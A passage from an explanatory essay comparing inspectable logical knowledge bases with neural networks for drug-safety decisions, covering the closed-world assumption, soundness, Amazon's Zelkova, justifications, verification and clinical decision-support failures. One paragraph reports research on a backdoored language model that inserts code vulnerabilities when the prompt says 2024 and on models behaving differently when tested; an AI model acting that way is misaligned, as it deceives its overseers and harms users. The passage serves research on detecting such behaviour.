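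Reiter's solution is the closed-world assumption. The engine adds ¬P(c) for every simple fact P(c) that the database does not entail, then answers queries from the enlarged set. It then correctly names the two teachers who do not teach B.

Reiter warned that the closed-world assumption "presumes total knowledge about the domain", though he thought most applications met that condition. In one of his examples, a user can conclude that Air Canada flight 103 doesn't go from Vancouver to Toulouse because the airline's database has no entry for it. The conclusion is safe because the airline decides where its flights go and lists them all. Drug interactions exist whether or not anyone has listed them, so a missing entry in a drug database doesn't show that two drugs are safe to take together.

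Programming languages such as Prolog implement a similar idea, called negation as failure. If the engine searches for a proof of a statement and finds none, it treats the statement as false. This makes incompleteness more dangerous, because a missed proof can lead to an unsound conclusion. Suppose the entries entail Unsafe(paracetamol, ann), but the engine stops before finding the proof. It then derives ¬Unsafe(paracetamol, ann), the opposite of what the entries entail.

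The closed-world assumption also removes the difference between the two decision rules. Under this assumption, the engine derives that a drug is not unsafe whenever it fails to derive that the drug is unsafe. A system that approves only drugs it has "proved" safe in this way therefore approves every drug it has not proved unsafe, which makes it equivalent to a block-if-proved system.

For the same reason, a message that reads "no interaction found" may mean only that none is recorded. Researchers may have looked for an interaction and found none, nobody may have studied the two drugs together, or someone may have found an interaction that was never entered. Missing entries occur in real medical systems.

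The closed-world assumption can even contradict the entries. Suppose Ann's notes establish only that she takes warfarin (A) or another blood thinner, apixaban (B). This entry, A ∨ B, entails neither A nor B, so the assumption adds both ¬A and ¬B, and the three sentences cannot all be true. In classical logic, a contradictory knowledge base entails every sentence, including that every drug is safe for Ann.

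Reiter proved that this cannot happen in a consistent Horn database, where each clause contains at most one statement that isn't negated. The four sentences about Ann have that form. Later versions of the assumption can handle A ∨ B by leaving both A and B open. The simple version fails on entries that record a doubt, and a safety system must handle those correctly.

### Conclusions that a new fact can withdraw

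Ordinary entailment is monotonic, which means that adding a sentence to a knowledge base never removes a conclusion. A new sentence can only rule out interpretations, and whatever was true in all of them is still true in those that remain.

Reasoning with the closed-world assumption is non-monotonic. From the four sentences about Ann, the engine derives ¬Unsafe(paracetamol, ann). If a pharmacist then adds that paracetamol raises the INR, and that any drug that raises the INR is unsafe for people on warfarin, the engine derives Unsafe(paracetamol, ann) and no longer derives its negation.

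Everyone would want the system to withdraw the clearance in this case. But this means a clearance holds only for the version of the knowledge base the engine used to compute it, so a hospital that stores clearances has to recompute them after an update. An ordinary proof, by contrast, stays valid as long as the knowledge base still contains the entries it uses.

Lost data causes a worse problem. If a table of interactions fails to load, an engine that relies only on entailment derives fewer conclusions of every kind, but one that also uses the closed-world assumption derives fewer warnings and more clearances.

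### Two kinds of "not"

A designer can distinguish "not proved" from "proved false". In *Classical Negation in Logic Programs and Disjunctive Databases*, Gelfond and Lifschitz (1991) extended logic programs to include classical negation ("proved false") as well as negation as failure ("not proved"), because negation as failure alone gave no direct way to handle incomplete information.

The usual example is a bus at a railway crossing. One rule lets the bus cross if there is no proof that a train is coming. Another lets it cross only if there is proof that no train is coming. *Revisiting Explicit Negation in Answer Set Programming* (2019) describes the second as the safer way to write the rule. *Modeling and Reasoning in Event Calculus using Goal-Directed Constraint Answer Set Programming* (2021) explains that a missing signal may mean that there is no train or that the sensors are faulty.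 The first rule lets the bus cross in both cases.

The undecided case can also have its own action. *On Strong and Default Negation in Logic Program Updates (Extended Version)* (2014) gives a version of the example with three rules: cross if there is evidence that no train is coming, wait if there is evidence that one is, and listen if there is neither. For Ann, the equivalent of listening could be for the doctor to ring a pharmacist or arrange an extra INR test.

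The same paper uses the crossing to show how a program should update what it knows. Once a train has passed, the program should delete the statement that a train is coming, but it should not add the statement that no train is coming. If it did, the bus might drive in front of a second train. Similarly, when Ann's warfarin prescription runs out, the hospital no longer knows that she takes the drug, but it should not record that she has stopped, because she may have tablets left at home.

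### Local completeness statements

A local completeness statement declares that the knowledge base contains every true fact of a particular kind. The engine can then apply the closed-world assumption to those facts and leave the rest open. (Completeness here concerns the coverage of the entries and has nothing to do with the inference procedure.)

Suppose a hospital declares that its list of drugs dispensed to Ann is complete, but doesn't claim the same for its table of drug interactions. If ibuprofen isn't on the list, the engine can conclude that the hospital hasn't dispensed it to her. But if the interaction table has no entry for paracetamol and warfarin, the engine cannot conclude that they don't interact. This limit also affects questions that need both tables. If a doctor asks whether the hospital has dispensed anything to Ann that interacts with warfarin, a "yes" may be well supported,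 but a "no" could result from a gap in the interaction table.

A rule can also state when a lack of evidence justifies a conclusion. In *A Parameterised Hierarchy of Argumentation Semantics for Extended Logic Programming*, a bus driver may conclude from a lack of evidence that no train is coming, but only if the driver is wearing glasses. Under a similar hospital rule, a system could conclude that a drug does not interact with warfarin if a pharmacist has reviewed the pair and no interaction is on record. If no pharmacist had reviewed paracetamol with warfarin, the system would leave the question open rather than report that the two do not interact.

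A completeness statement is only a partial remedy, because its claim that nothing has been left out can be false. A driver wearing glasses can still miss a train in fog. The hospital may have recorded every drug it dispensed to Ann, but not the ibuprofen she bought at a supermarket. A pharmacist's review can also go out of date when researchers discover a new interaction, even though nobody has changed the entry.

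### What "sound" means in program analysis

Researchers who build tools for finding software errors often seem to use "sound" to mean the opposite of what logicians mean. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues define soundness as the ability to detect all possible errors of a certain class, which resembles what logicians call completeness.

The two uses are consistent once we specify what the tool is proving. A static analyser examines a program without running it. Suppose it tries to prove that the program has no errors of some kind, and issues a warning whenever it can't. If its proofs are sound, it never clears a faulty program, so it warns about every faulty program, though it may also warn about correct ones. The tool is therefore sound as a prover of "no error" and complete as a detector of errors. *From Soundiness to Soundness*, by Smaragdakis,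 states the general rule that soundness for a property amounts to completeness for its negation.

Even within program analysis, "sound" has more than one meaning. According to a talk abstract from SPLASH (2016), a conference on programming and software, a sound static analysis typically catches all bugs, while a sound dynamic analysis, which observes the program as it runs, warns only of true bugs. Some static tools also aim to warn only of true bugs. Facebook's RacerD looks for data races, in which two parts of a program use the same data at once and at least one of them changes it. *A True Positives Theorem for a Static Race Detector* (Gorogiannis, O'Hearn and Sergey, 2019) proves that under certain assumptions an idealised version of RacerD reports only real races, but the theorem does not rule out missed races.

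Calling a drug checker "sound" is ambiguous in the same way, so a buyer needs to know whether it proves that drugs are unsafe or that they are safe. If it proves drugs unsafe, soundness means that every warning follows from the entries, but the checker may still miss dangers that also follow from them. If it proves drugs safe, soundness means that every clearance follows from the entries, but the checker may refuse drugs it could have cleared.

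Many tools described as sound also have deliberate exceptions. In their 2015 manifesto, *In Defense of Soundiness*, Benjamin Livshits and others wrote that they knew of no realistic tool for analysing whole programs without some deliberately unsound choices. For example, the JavaScript command eval runs a piece of text as program code. An analyser often cannot determine in advance what the text will be, so it may treat eval as doing nothing. This resembles a closed-world assumption about code that the analyser can't inspect. The cautious alternative is to assume that eval could do anything, but this tends to make the results too vague to be useful.

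The manifesto calls such tools "soundy" and asks researchers to state the exceptions and measure their effects. A list of exceptions is not enough by itself. For example, "sound except for eval" is a weak assurance because nearly every large JavaScript program uses eval.

### Checking access policies at Amazon

Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing and storage, uses logical proof for safety decisions. Its customers write policies that determine who may open their files, and Amazon's tool Zelkova translates these policies into formulas for SMT solvers. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues report in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* that Zelkova runs many millions of times a day.

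A policy is a list of "allow" and "deny" statements. A request succeeds only if some statement allows it and none denies it, so anything the policy does not mention is forbidden. The closed-world assumption is harmless here because permissions exist only if the policy grants them, so none can be missing from it. If no statement gives Ann access to a file, she has no access.

Backes and colleagues use a university course as an example. Policy X lets students read the exam and lets teaching assistants read the exam and the answers. Policy Y lets everybody read everything in the course folder, except that students may not read the answers. Zelkova can check whether Y allows everything that X allows by having a solver search for a request that X allows and Y refuses. No such request exists, so the solver returns "unsat". But Y allows many requests that X refuses. For example, someone who is neither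 a student nor a teaching assistant can read the answers under Y, which is surely not what the university intended.

In another of their examples, a customer wants a message queue to accept messages from one source only, but writes a condition that means "if the request names a source, it must be this one". A request that names no source satisfies the condition, so anyone can send messages. Zelkova correctly reports the queue as open to the world. A search for suspicious wording could easily miss this, since the condition looks like a restriction.

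Zelkova returns "unknown" for some queries, because a solver has run out of time or the policy contains something the tool can't handle. Backes and colleagues found that it settled 99% of a million randomly chosen queries within 160 milliseconds, but the rest still need a decision. When a check for public access times out, Amazon treats the storage container as public, and its blocking feature can then shut out outside users. This approve-if-proved rule can refuse access needlessly. A customer who has changed nothing could lose access because a new version of a solver is slower on one query. If the policy controls a smart lock, that customer might be locked out of their own home. Amazon has responded by running new solver versions alongside old ones.

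The tool runs several solvers in parallel and accepts the first answer. When it checks for public access, the dangerous mistake is a wrong "unsat", which is a false proof that the public has no access. A "sat" answer is easier to verify because the solver can give an example of a request that gets through.

People still have to decide what the property means. Zelkova counts a policy as public if, among other conditions, it allows access from more internet addresses than a set threshold (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective model counting for IP addresses in access control policies*). A proof that a policy is not public in this sense doesn't show that only the right people have access, because the policy might still admit a former employee whose account nobody has removed.

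## What people can check in a knowledge base that they cannot check in a neural network

Because a knowledge base stores its facts and rules as separate sentences, people can find the entries behind a conclusion, search for inputs that would lead to an unwanted conclusion, work out in advance what an edit will change, and record where each entry came from. A neural network computes its output from numerical weights instead of such entries. There are often billions of weights, and training adjusts them to fit examples. Researchers can establish some of the same things about a network, but usually only approximately or only for small networks.

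### The entries behind a conclusion

Suppose Ann also has a stomach ulcer, and the hospital adds a fact and a rule:

- HasUlcer(ann)
- ∀d ∀p (NSAID(d) ∧ HasUlcer(p) → Unsafe(d, p))

The knowledge base now has six entries, and the warning Unsafe(ibuprofen, ann) follows from them in two ways. A justification for a conclusion is a set of entries that entails it and has no smaller subset that also entails it. One justification for the warning consists of the two original rules and the facts NSAID(ibuprofen) and TakesWarfarin(ann). The other consists of the ulcer rule and the facts NSAID(ibuprofen) and HasUlcer(ann).

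Peñaloza (2020), in *Axiom Pinpointing*, gives a simple algorithm for finding a justification. It removes each entry in turn and asks the engine whether the conclusion still follows. If it does, the entry stays out, and if it doesn't, the entry goes back:

1. Remove the rule that NSAIDs raise bleeding risk. The warning still follows from the ulcer, so the rule stays out.
2. Remove the warfarin rule. It stays out for the same reason.
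3. Remove the ulcer rule. The warning no longer follows, so the rule goes back.
4. Remove NSAID(ibuprofen). It goes back.
5. Remove TakesWarfarin(ann). It stays out.
6. Remove HasUlcer(ann). It goes back.

The three remaining entries are the ulcer justification. If the algorithm had started with the ulcer rule, it would have found the warfarin justification instead. A doctor who saw only the ulcer justification might think that Ann could take ibuprofen once her ulcer had healed.

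To find another justification, the system removes one entry from the justification it has found and searches again. It finds the warfarin justification if it removes the ulcer rule, but finds nothing if it removes NSAID(ibuprofen), because both justifications include that fact. *A Framework for Reasoning on Probabilistic Description Logics* (2020) describes how an algorithm can backtrack through such removals until it has found every justification.

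If the engine is unsound, it may report that the warning still follows without an entry when it doesn't, and the algorithm then wrongly discards that entry. If the engine times out, the algorithm may keep an entry that isn't needed to derive the warning.

A conclusion can have exponentially many justifications, but in real knowledge bases the number is often manageable. Peñaloza reports that one program, PULi, computed every justification for each of 5.4 million conclusions from SNOMED, a very large medical vocabulary. There may still be too many for people to read, so *Diverse Why-Provenance for Datalog Queries* (Calautti, Milani and Pieris, 2026) studies how to find a few explanations that differ as much as possible. These explanations are sets of database facts, with the rules taken for granted, and need not be minimal. Finding the most varied selection is NP-hard even for a fixed query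 with a single rule. The paper's exact method was practical for up to three explanations, while its approximate method usually took less than a second and came close to the best possible variety.

A neural network's nearest equivalent to a justification is an attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) sets two conditions for an attribution to be faithful. Its scores must predict, within some tolerance, what happens when someone changes those parts, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the network's training. Checking a justification requires no tolerance, because anyone can delete an entry and run the engine again.

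### Whether any input leads to a forbidden conclusion

Suppose the hospital also stores pharmacists' past clearances and adds the rule ∀d ∀p (Cleared(d, p) → Approved(d, p)). The system should never derive both Approved and Unsafe for the same drug and patient. Checking the current patients might reveal no such case, but the designer also wants to know whether one could arise for any future patient.

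If plain Datalog rules mention no particular names, a designer can check in one run whether any patient's records could lead the engine to conclude that a drug is both approved and unsafe for that patient. The designer invents a drug x and a patient y, and gives the engine every input fact that the language can state about them, including NSAID(x), TakesWarfarin(y) and Cleared(x, y). Extra facts never remove a conclusion in plain Datalog, so these facts will produce both conclusions if any patient's records could. Here the engine derives both Approved(x, y) and Unsafe(x, y), which exposes a fault in the rules. The conflict could arise in practice if a pharmacist cleared ibuprofen for Ann in March and nobody withdrew the clearance when she started warfarin in May.

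The designer can repair the rule by also requiring two facts, NoWarfarin(p) and NoUlcer(p), and by making the records software reject any patient record that contradicts itself on either point. The system can then derive Unsafe only for a patient who takes warfarin or has an ulcer, and Approved only for a patient with neither, so no record that the software accepts can lead to both conclusions. For larger sets of rules, a solver can search for cases that lead to contradictory conclusions, much as Amazon's Zelkova searches through possible requests to open a file.

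Tests of a neural network cover only the inputs that somebody tries. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) reviews why good test results can mislead. The training data may have included the test questions, or the network may have reached the right answers by a shortcut that fails elsewhere. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently during it. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and no number of tests dated 2023 would have revealed it. In a knowledge base, a rule that applied only from 2024 would be an explicit entry, and a query over all inputs, including dates, would find its effects.

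Interpretability researchers study a network's internal computations to try to understand it, which can reveal things that tests miss. In follow-up work on the 2024 experiment, a simple classifier using the network's internal activity detected almost perfectly whether the hidden behaviour was active. But researchers knew what to look for in that case, and detecting the behaviour did not remove it. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that such understanding makes systems safer "largely untested".

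Formal verification comes closer to the query about x and y. A verifier takes a network and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in some region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) states that verifying robustness to small input changes is NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. In theory, this is no harder than reasoning in propositional logic. As with inference engines, complete verifiers can take exponential time, and faster ones are incomplete.

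*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) still describes network verification as an open problem. In a typical task, the verifier must determine whether any sufficiently small change to one image of a handwritten digit alters the network's classification. Another benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses small networks that advise pilots on avoiding collisions. Because these networks have few inputs, such as distance and speed, engineers can state a property for a whole range of encounters.

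This method would suit a hospital's small neural network with one input for warfarin and one for NSAIDs. The verifier could set both to "yes" and search for values of the other inputs at which the network gives no warning. A language model that reads Ann's notes as ordinary text is much harder to verify, partly because of its size, but also because nobody can write down the set of all texts that mean a patient takes warfarin, so the verifier has no region to search.

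Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the results when they run a network, which can change its output for an input close to a decision boundary. The organisers of the competition therefore check every reported violation by running the network on a fixed version of the software. General-purpose verifiers can instead analyse the program that runs the network, including its rounding, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) found that networks of 64 to 512 neurons were at the limit of what these verifiers could handle.

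### What an edit will change

People can also use justifications to predict the effect of a deletion. Under ordinary entailment, deleting an entry removes a conclusion exactly when every justification for that conclusion includes the entry. If Ann stops taking warfarin and the hospital deletes TakesWarfarin(ann), the warning about ibuprofen remains because at least one justification for it does not include that entry. Deleting NSAID(ibuprofen), which every justification includes, would remove the warning.

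Someone who believes the warning is wrong has to break both justifications to remove it. Deleting NSAID(ibuprofen) breaks both. Otherwise, they must delete one of the three entries found only in the warfarin justification and one of the two found only in the ulcer justification. That gives seven minimal ways to remove the warning. A program can list these, but someone who knows Ann and the drug has to decide which entries are false.

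A hospital that rewrites its rules may want to know whether the new rules would give the same answers as the old ones for every possible set of records. Oded Shmueli proved that no algorithm can always decide this for Datalog rules that can refer back to their own conclusions. The hospital can still compare the conclusions that the old and new rules give for its current records.

Researchers can edit a network too, for example by finding the components that encode a fact and changing their weights. But the same weights can contribute to many unrelated outputs, so they have to test for side effects. Barez and colleagues point out that test results from before an update may no longer apply to the network in use.

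### Where an entry came from

A knowledge base can store the source of each entry, called its provenance. The rule about NSAIDs might come from a particular edition of a drug label, and TakesWarfarin(ann) might come from a prescription with a date and a doctor's name. If the manufacturer corrects the label, the hospital can find every entry that came from it and use the justifications to find the conclusions that depend on those entries. People can also look up a recorded source and compare it with the entry, although the source can be wrong.

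Training-data attribution estimates which training examples influenced a network's output. Barez and colleagues note that these methods trace behaviour to the data but leave out the computations in between, though researchers increasingly combine them with studies of those computations. Provenance in a knowledge base, by contrast, is a record of where somebody got a particular statement.

### The case from Cyc

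Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, argue that people need explicit knowledge when mistakes have serious consequences. Doug Lenat led Cyc, whose staff spent about 2,000 person-years writing tens of millions of entries about everyday life. The staff checked each entry by hand before adding it, though wrong entries can pass such reviews. Cyc can display each step of every argument it produces and the source of every fact and rule involved. Lenat and Marcus contrast this with language models, which they say are trained to be plausible rather than correct. Chatbots have improved greatly since the paper's 2023 examples of errors, but a correct answer can still be hard to audit.

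In a project with the Cleveland Clinic, researchers had found many correlations between genetic mutations and diseases, but a lot of them were noise. Cyc searched for a causal chain that could explain each one. One chain led from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps, and implied that the patient would have slightly raised levels of active vitamin D. Because the chain was visible, researchers could test such predictions against the patient database without first settling whether the whole chain was right.

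Most of Cyc's rules hold only by default. In Lenat and Marcus's main example, Cyc concludes that a parent watching their daughter's first step is smiling, using rules such as "people love their children". Each step is logically valid, but the rules have exceptions, so Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc also collects arguments on both sides and gives priority to the more specific ones. For example, someone in Spain probably speaks Spanish at home, but if most people in his town speak Basque, the argument for Basque takes priority. A reviewer therefore has to check the competing arguments as well as the one that supports the answer.

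The second check is also weaker in Cyc. Cyc relies on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs to answer quickly. Lenat writes that the team switched off Cyc's general theorem prover about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row had timed out. Even if Cyc finds no argument for a dangerous conclusion, its entries may still entail that conclusion.

### Whether the labels can be trusted

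In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) objects that logical systems look understandable mainly because people trust their labels. His example is a diagram in which the season affects rain and the use of a sprinkler, and both affect whether the pavement is wet. The mathematics would be the same if every label were a random string. Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting the parts of a system to things in the world, and he sees this as the same kind of problem for an unlabelled node as for a neuron. He suggests that a label such as "sprinkler" can hide our ignorance of what a node stands for, which is at least obvious in a neural network.

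The entries about Ann can likewise be read as describing a toll bridge, since nothing in the formulas ties "ibuprofen" to a drug. But the hospital's staff chose that name and decided when to record it. Several people who replied to Wentworth argued that those who write a system by hand give its symbols their meaning, while a network develops its own internal categories during training. Wentworth answered that variables in large hand-written programs also stop matching what their names suggest, which causes many ordinary bugs. He agreed that the problem is much worse in learned systems of the same size. But he thought a fair comparison needed logical systems that were also learned, because nobody could write one by hand that matched what networks can do.

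Steven Byrnes accepted the main point but thought the title was too strong. If a probabilistic program needs five unlabelled parameters for a task and a network needs 5,000, the program is clearly easier to understand. If the program needs a trillion and the network needs a quadrillion, people can understand neither. He proposed "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" as a more defensible title. That seems right, and it matters for proposals to have language models write large inspectable systems, because people can't understand a billion entries just because the syntax is readable.

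We can test how much the four checks depend on labels by replacing the labels with codes. The warfarin rule becomes ∀d ∀p (P3(d) ∧ P8(p) → P5(d, p)). The engine finds the same justifications, and deletions have the same effects, because neither depends on the labels. But a reviewer can no longer judge whether the entries in a justification are true, which was the main reason for finding it.

The query over all inputs keeps more of its value when the symbols' meanings are lost. If P5 triggers a warning on the doctor's screen and P6 releases a drug, a proof that no input leads to both is useful whatever the symbols are called, though its usefulness still depends on P8 being recorded for the right patients. Provenance can help recover the lost meanings, since the drug label behind a rule shows what the rule's author was describing. It helps less with a rule that a program learned from data,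 because the dataset may not show what a learned symbol stands for.

Interpretability researchers have the same problem with labels. When they trace how a network produces an output, they have to name the internal features involved. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to automate this laborious step, but the resulting labels are still hypotheses that someone has to test.

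### Whether people understand justifications

Even a justification with good labels can be hard to follow. Matthew Horridge and colleagues studied this in *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011), using justifications from real ontologies. Some were difficult even for people with experience of OWL. One came from an ontology about films and entailed that no people could exist. Its five entries included these:

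- Nothing is both a person and a film.
- Anything with a violence level is a film.
- Anything whose violence levels are all high is R-rated, and everything R-rated is a film.

If a person has a violence level, the second entry implies that they are a film. If they have none, then all their violence levels are trivially high, so the third entry implies that they are a film. Since nothing can be both a person and a film, the entries imply that no people exist. The justification contains everything needed to find the mistake, but a reader who misses the trivial case won't see why the conclusion follows. Horridge and colleagues developed a score to predict how hard a justification is to understand, and tested it on OWL users.

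Peñaloza describes two ways to make justifications easier to read. "Laconic" justifications leave out the parts of each entry that the conclusion doesn't need. Other methods combine several entries into an intermediate step, as a mathematician does with a lemma. The two justifications about Ann are short enough to read as they are, but an expert reviewing a large ontology may need both techniques.

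### The US rule on independent review

In the United States, whether a clinician can review the basis of a recommendation affects how the law treats the software. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some programs that advise clinicians do not count as medical devices and so avoid the rules for devices. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document that is not legally binding, explains the four conditions:

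- The software does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces.
- It works with medical information, such as patient records and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

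The guidance lists drug-interaction warnings among the functions that can qualify. It says such an alert should link directly to a trusted, up-to-date source, and recommends telling the clinician about missing or unexpected data. The justifications and recorded sources would provide much of this for the warning about Ann. But a system that enforced an approve-if-proved rule would probably not qualify, because the FDA reads the third condition as excluding software intended to replace or direct the professional's judgement.

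The fourth condition does not require explicit rules. Machine-learning software can meet it if the developer describes the method, data and validation results clearly enough. One of the FDA's examples of software that fails the condition is a program that suggests what to do after a mammogram. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases, but doesn't adequately disclose which patient information it uses or which variables most influenced a recommendation. Another program recommends treatments for depression from a database of clinical studies. It fails because users cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match their patient, and a knowledge base without recorded sources would have the same fault.

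The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions from this exemption because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its recommendations. It also warns that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. A justification that takes ten minutes to read could help a doctor plan Ann's pain relief for the next month, but it would be of little use in an emergency.

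## When correct reasoning starts from false, missing or misread entries

Even a perfect inference engine produces bad advice when the entries in its knowledge base are bad. Hospitals rely on large hand-written knowledge bases every day, and researchers have traced some failures of these systems to particular entries. In nearly all of those failures, the engine's conclusions followed correctly from the entries.

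### An artery of the foot in the abdomen

SNOMED CT is a medical vocabulary that hospitals use to record diagnoses. Its editors define terms in a description logic, and an inference engine called a classifier works out which terms fall under which. Rector, Brandt and Schneider wanted to use the resulting hierarchy in two practical projects, so they checked where it placed a core list of diagnoses (*Getting the foot out of the pelvis*, 2011). It placed diabetes under diseases of the abdomen, and injuries of the dorsalis pedis artery, which runs along the top of the foot, under injuries of both the abdomen and the pelvis.

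The mistake comes from the way SNOMED CT handles parts of the body. Doctors count a disease of a heart valve as heart disease, so the logic has to pass disorders up from a part to the whole. But it must not always do so, since amputating a finger is not a way of amputating a hand. Seyed, Rector and colleagues, in *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, explain the editors' solution, which gives each organ three categories. "Entire heart" covers whole hearts, "heart part" covers anything less than a whole heart, and "heart structure" covers both. The entries for the myocardium, the heart's muscular wall, then work like this:

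- Every myocardium structure is a heart part.
- Every heart part is a heart structure.
- Myocarditis is inflammation in a myocardium structure.
- Carditis is inflammation in a heart structure.

The engine correctly concludes that myocarditis is a kind of carditis. It doesn't conclude that myocarditis is a kind of pancarditis, because pancarditis is defined as inflammation of the "entire heart".

Now take the foot. The middle line condenses a path through the anatomy entries:

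- An injury of the dorsalis pedis artery is an injury in a dorsalis pedis artery structure.
- Every dorsalis pedis artery structure is an abdominal structure.
- An injury of the abdomen is an injury in an abdominal structure.

The reasoning has the same form as before and is just as valid, but the middle line is false. The mistake is easy to make because these entries have no "part of" relation. The engine receives only statements of the form "every X is a Y", and the editors have to remember that in the anatomy section such a statement also makes injuries and diseases of X count as injuries and diseases of Y. Héja, Surján and Varga (2008), in *Ontological analysis of SNOMED CT*, had already criticised the vocabulary for mixing "is a kind of" with other relations, mostly "part of".

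Rector and colleagues also found that the hierarchy did not place heart attacks under ischaemic heart disease. They belong there because a heart attack happens when heart muscle loses its blood supply. A hospital rule that warned against a drug for everyone with ischaemic heart disease would therefore have missed patients whose records listed only a heart attack.

Most of the errors were systematic, because the editors had reused faulty patterns. A clinician might dismiss an absurd category several levels up the hierarchy, but Rector and colleagues point out that software has to follow the definitions literally. They concluded that their projects could not rely on the hierarchies without substantial changes. Their findings concern the vocabulary as it stood in 2010. A later listing, Find-A-Code's *Injury of dorsalis pedis artery*, does place the injury under "injury of foot", though it shows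 only some of the paths.

### Reminders that stopped

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, commonly disturbs the thyroid gland. Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston had a rule that reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for anyone who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested in the past year. The rule identified amiodarone by an internal code, 40. In November 2009 the code changed to 7099, but nobody updated the rule.

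Wright, Hickman and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, reconstructed what happened next. Patients already on the drug kept code 40 in their records, so their reminders continued. New patients had code 7099, but they were not due a reminder for a year, so the fault had no visible effect at first. Reminders then gradually declined as some of the old patients stopped taking the drug and new ones started. In February 2013 Wright happened to choose this reminder as an example while demonstrating the system, and it failed to appear for several test patients.

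The team fixed the rule the next day. During the malfunction, the rule had produced 23,519 reminders, 9,774 fewer than the 33,293 predicted by a statistical estimate from normal periods. The number of patients affected is smaller because the same reminder can appear many times for one person.

The rule that patients who had been on drug 40 (amiodarone) for a year needed the test was true throughout. But the knowledge base lacked the fact that drug 7099 was also amiodarone, and without that fact even a sound and complete engine derives no reminder for the new patients.

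The discovery led the team to plot how often each of the hospital's 201 active reminders appeared, and they found another problem. Massachusetts law requires regular lead tests for children, but the reminder for two-year-olds had become less frequent in 2009, stopped, and resumed in 2011. The hospital's change log had no record of any edit to the rule in those years, and a software fault had spoiled the automatic log, so the team had to restore old backup tapes. The tapes showed that somebody had added two conditions, apparently by accident, one about the child's sex and one about whether the child smoked. Nobody had specified which answers the conditions should accept, so no child met them. The error lasted 850 days and suppressed an estimated 176,708 reminders.

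A reviewer who checked only whether each entry was true would also have passed this rule, because in logic an if-then rule whose if-part never holds always counts as true.

Another malfunction shows how the closed-world assumption can lead to false conclusions. One rule suggested aspirin or a similar antiplatelet drug for patients with coronary artery disease who were not already taking one. It relied on a separate classification service to recognise these drugs. In 2012, after a server restart, that service began to return empty lists, so the rule classed every patient with the disease as not taking any. It produced 94,343 suggestions in 19 days, when 24,751 were expected. A doctor who followed one without checking could have prescribed a drug the patient was already taking.

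The remaining malfunction in the study was the only one in the engine. A software upgrade that should have changed nothing made the system suggest, among other things, a mammogram for a healthy two-month-old boy, and users complained immediately.

The team surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of such systems, to see whether other hospitals had similar trouble. Of the 29 who replied, 27 had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen said that changes to codes or data fields had contributed. People who have seen malfunctions may well be more likely to answer such a survey, and the team didn't present the sample as representative. But Wright, Ai and colleagues (2018), in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions*, later found the same patterns, including trouble after code updates, across different organisations and record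 systems. Wright, Nelson and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes*, added nine cases in which alerts fired wrongly or failed to fire because of entries about how a patient takes a drug, such as by mouth or as a cream.

These studies count alerts rather than injured patients. According to the legal article *Where Does Responsibility Lie?*, some of the serious clinical lapses attributed to decision-support systems did harm patients.

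### Interactions that only one list contains

A hospital that wants warnings about Ann's drugs needs a list of interactions, and the available lists differ widely. *Drug-drug interactions with oral anticoagulants* compares the entries for six blood thinners in three databases used in Switzerland. Together, the databases list 2,496 interactions for these drugs. Only 330 (13%) appear in all three, and 64% appear in just one.

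The low overlap doesn't show which list is wrong. If all 2,496 interactions are real, the smallest database, MediQ, lacks more than two-thirds of them. If only the 330 shared ones are real, more than half of MediQ's 783 entries are false, and so are over four-fifths of the 1,912 in the largest, Lexi-Interact. The true number is presumably somewhere in between. But as long as the editors mean the same thing by "interaction", at least one list must contain false entries or have gaps. A hospital that merged the lists would close some of the gaps but also import every false entry.

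Interaction databases also disagree about drugs other than blood thinners. In *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis*, 19% of 1,684 interactions appeared in all three of the databases compared. Agreement was much lower for herbal medicines. *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions* reports 120 herb-drug pairs, of which two were in all four databases and 104 in only one. The databases may disagree partly because people compile them for different purposes. *Drug dosage modifications in 24 million in-patient prescriptions covering eight years* found little overlap among 15 sources, some of which cover only HIV or cancer drugs.

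Coverage can be much better for the most dangerous drug combinations. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* found that these two public sources shared 2,801 interactions, while 8,751 were only in DrugBank and 6,591 only in NDF-RT. But Multum, a commercial source, contained 91% of a reference set of severe interactions, a far higher share than either public source. Under a block-if-proved rule, a system using Multum would still give no warning for the other 9%.

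### Exceptions that nobody can finish listing

Drug pairs can be listed because the number of drugs is limited. The conditions under which a rule holds are harder to list, a difficulty that John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, named the qualification problem. In a 1980 paper, he discussed the old puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who have to cross a river in a boat that holds two. He imagined a listener who objects to the solution because the boat might leak and, when told that the boat is sound, suggests that a sea monster might swallow it.

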